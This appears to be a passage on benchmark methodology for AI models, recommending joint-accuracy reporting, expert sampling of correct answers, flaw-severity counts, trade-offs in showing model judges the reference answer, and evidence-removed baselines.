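An evaluation should report joint accuracy next to final-answer accuracy. This requires checking every step or reference in the correct answers only, because wrong answers already count as failures. The checking usually requires a model judge, whose errors then affect the score. Ren and colleagues recommend auditing mixed benchmarks subject by subject.

Rating the severity of flaws takes little extra work once someone has found them. Yeadon and colleagues had to classify only 24 solutions out of 237. The drawback is that graders disagree, most of all about exploratory passages and repaired mistakes. Publishing counts for each severity class lets readers apply a stricter or looser rule.

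Experts should read a random sample of the correct answers. This is the most expensive item. Ren and colleagues used 21 doctoral-level experts to read 300 solutions, with only one reader per solution. Smaller differences between models require larger samples. Fifty correct answers from each of the two models in the example above would probably be enough to tell a rate of 5% from one of 30%, but telling 15% from 20% reliably would take about 900 from each.

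Model judges should not see the reference answer, because seeing it can make them overlook flaws in solutions with correct answers. But hiding it produces more false alarms. In the physics study, the average judge wrongly flagged 34.5% of clean solutions when the answer was hidden, and the published averages imply about 24% when it was shown. Hiding the answer may also be only a partial remedy, because Sun and colleagues suspect that judges work it out themselves.

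Questions about images or documents also need a baseline score, from a second run of the benchmark with the evidence removed and refusals counted separately from wrong answers. This takes little work compared with expert reading. Publishing both scores is better than discarding every question that some model can guess, because that may remove most of the benchmark. Mathematics problems have no image to remove, so the nearest equivalent is a new version with different numbers. Štefánik and colleagues' mathematicians are writing a general solution for each of 180 problems, so that a program can generate such versions and compute their answers.
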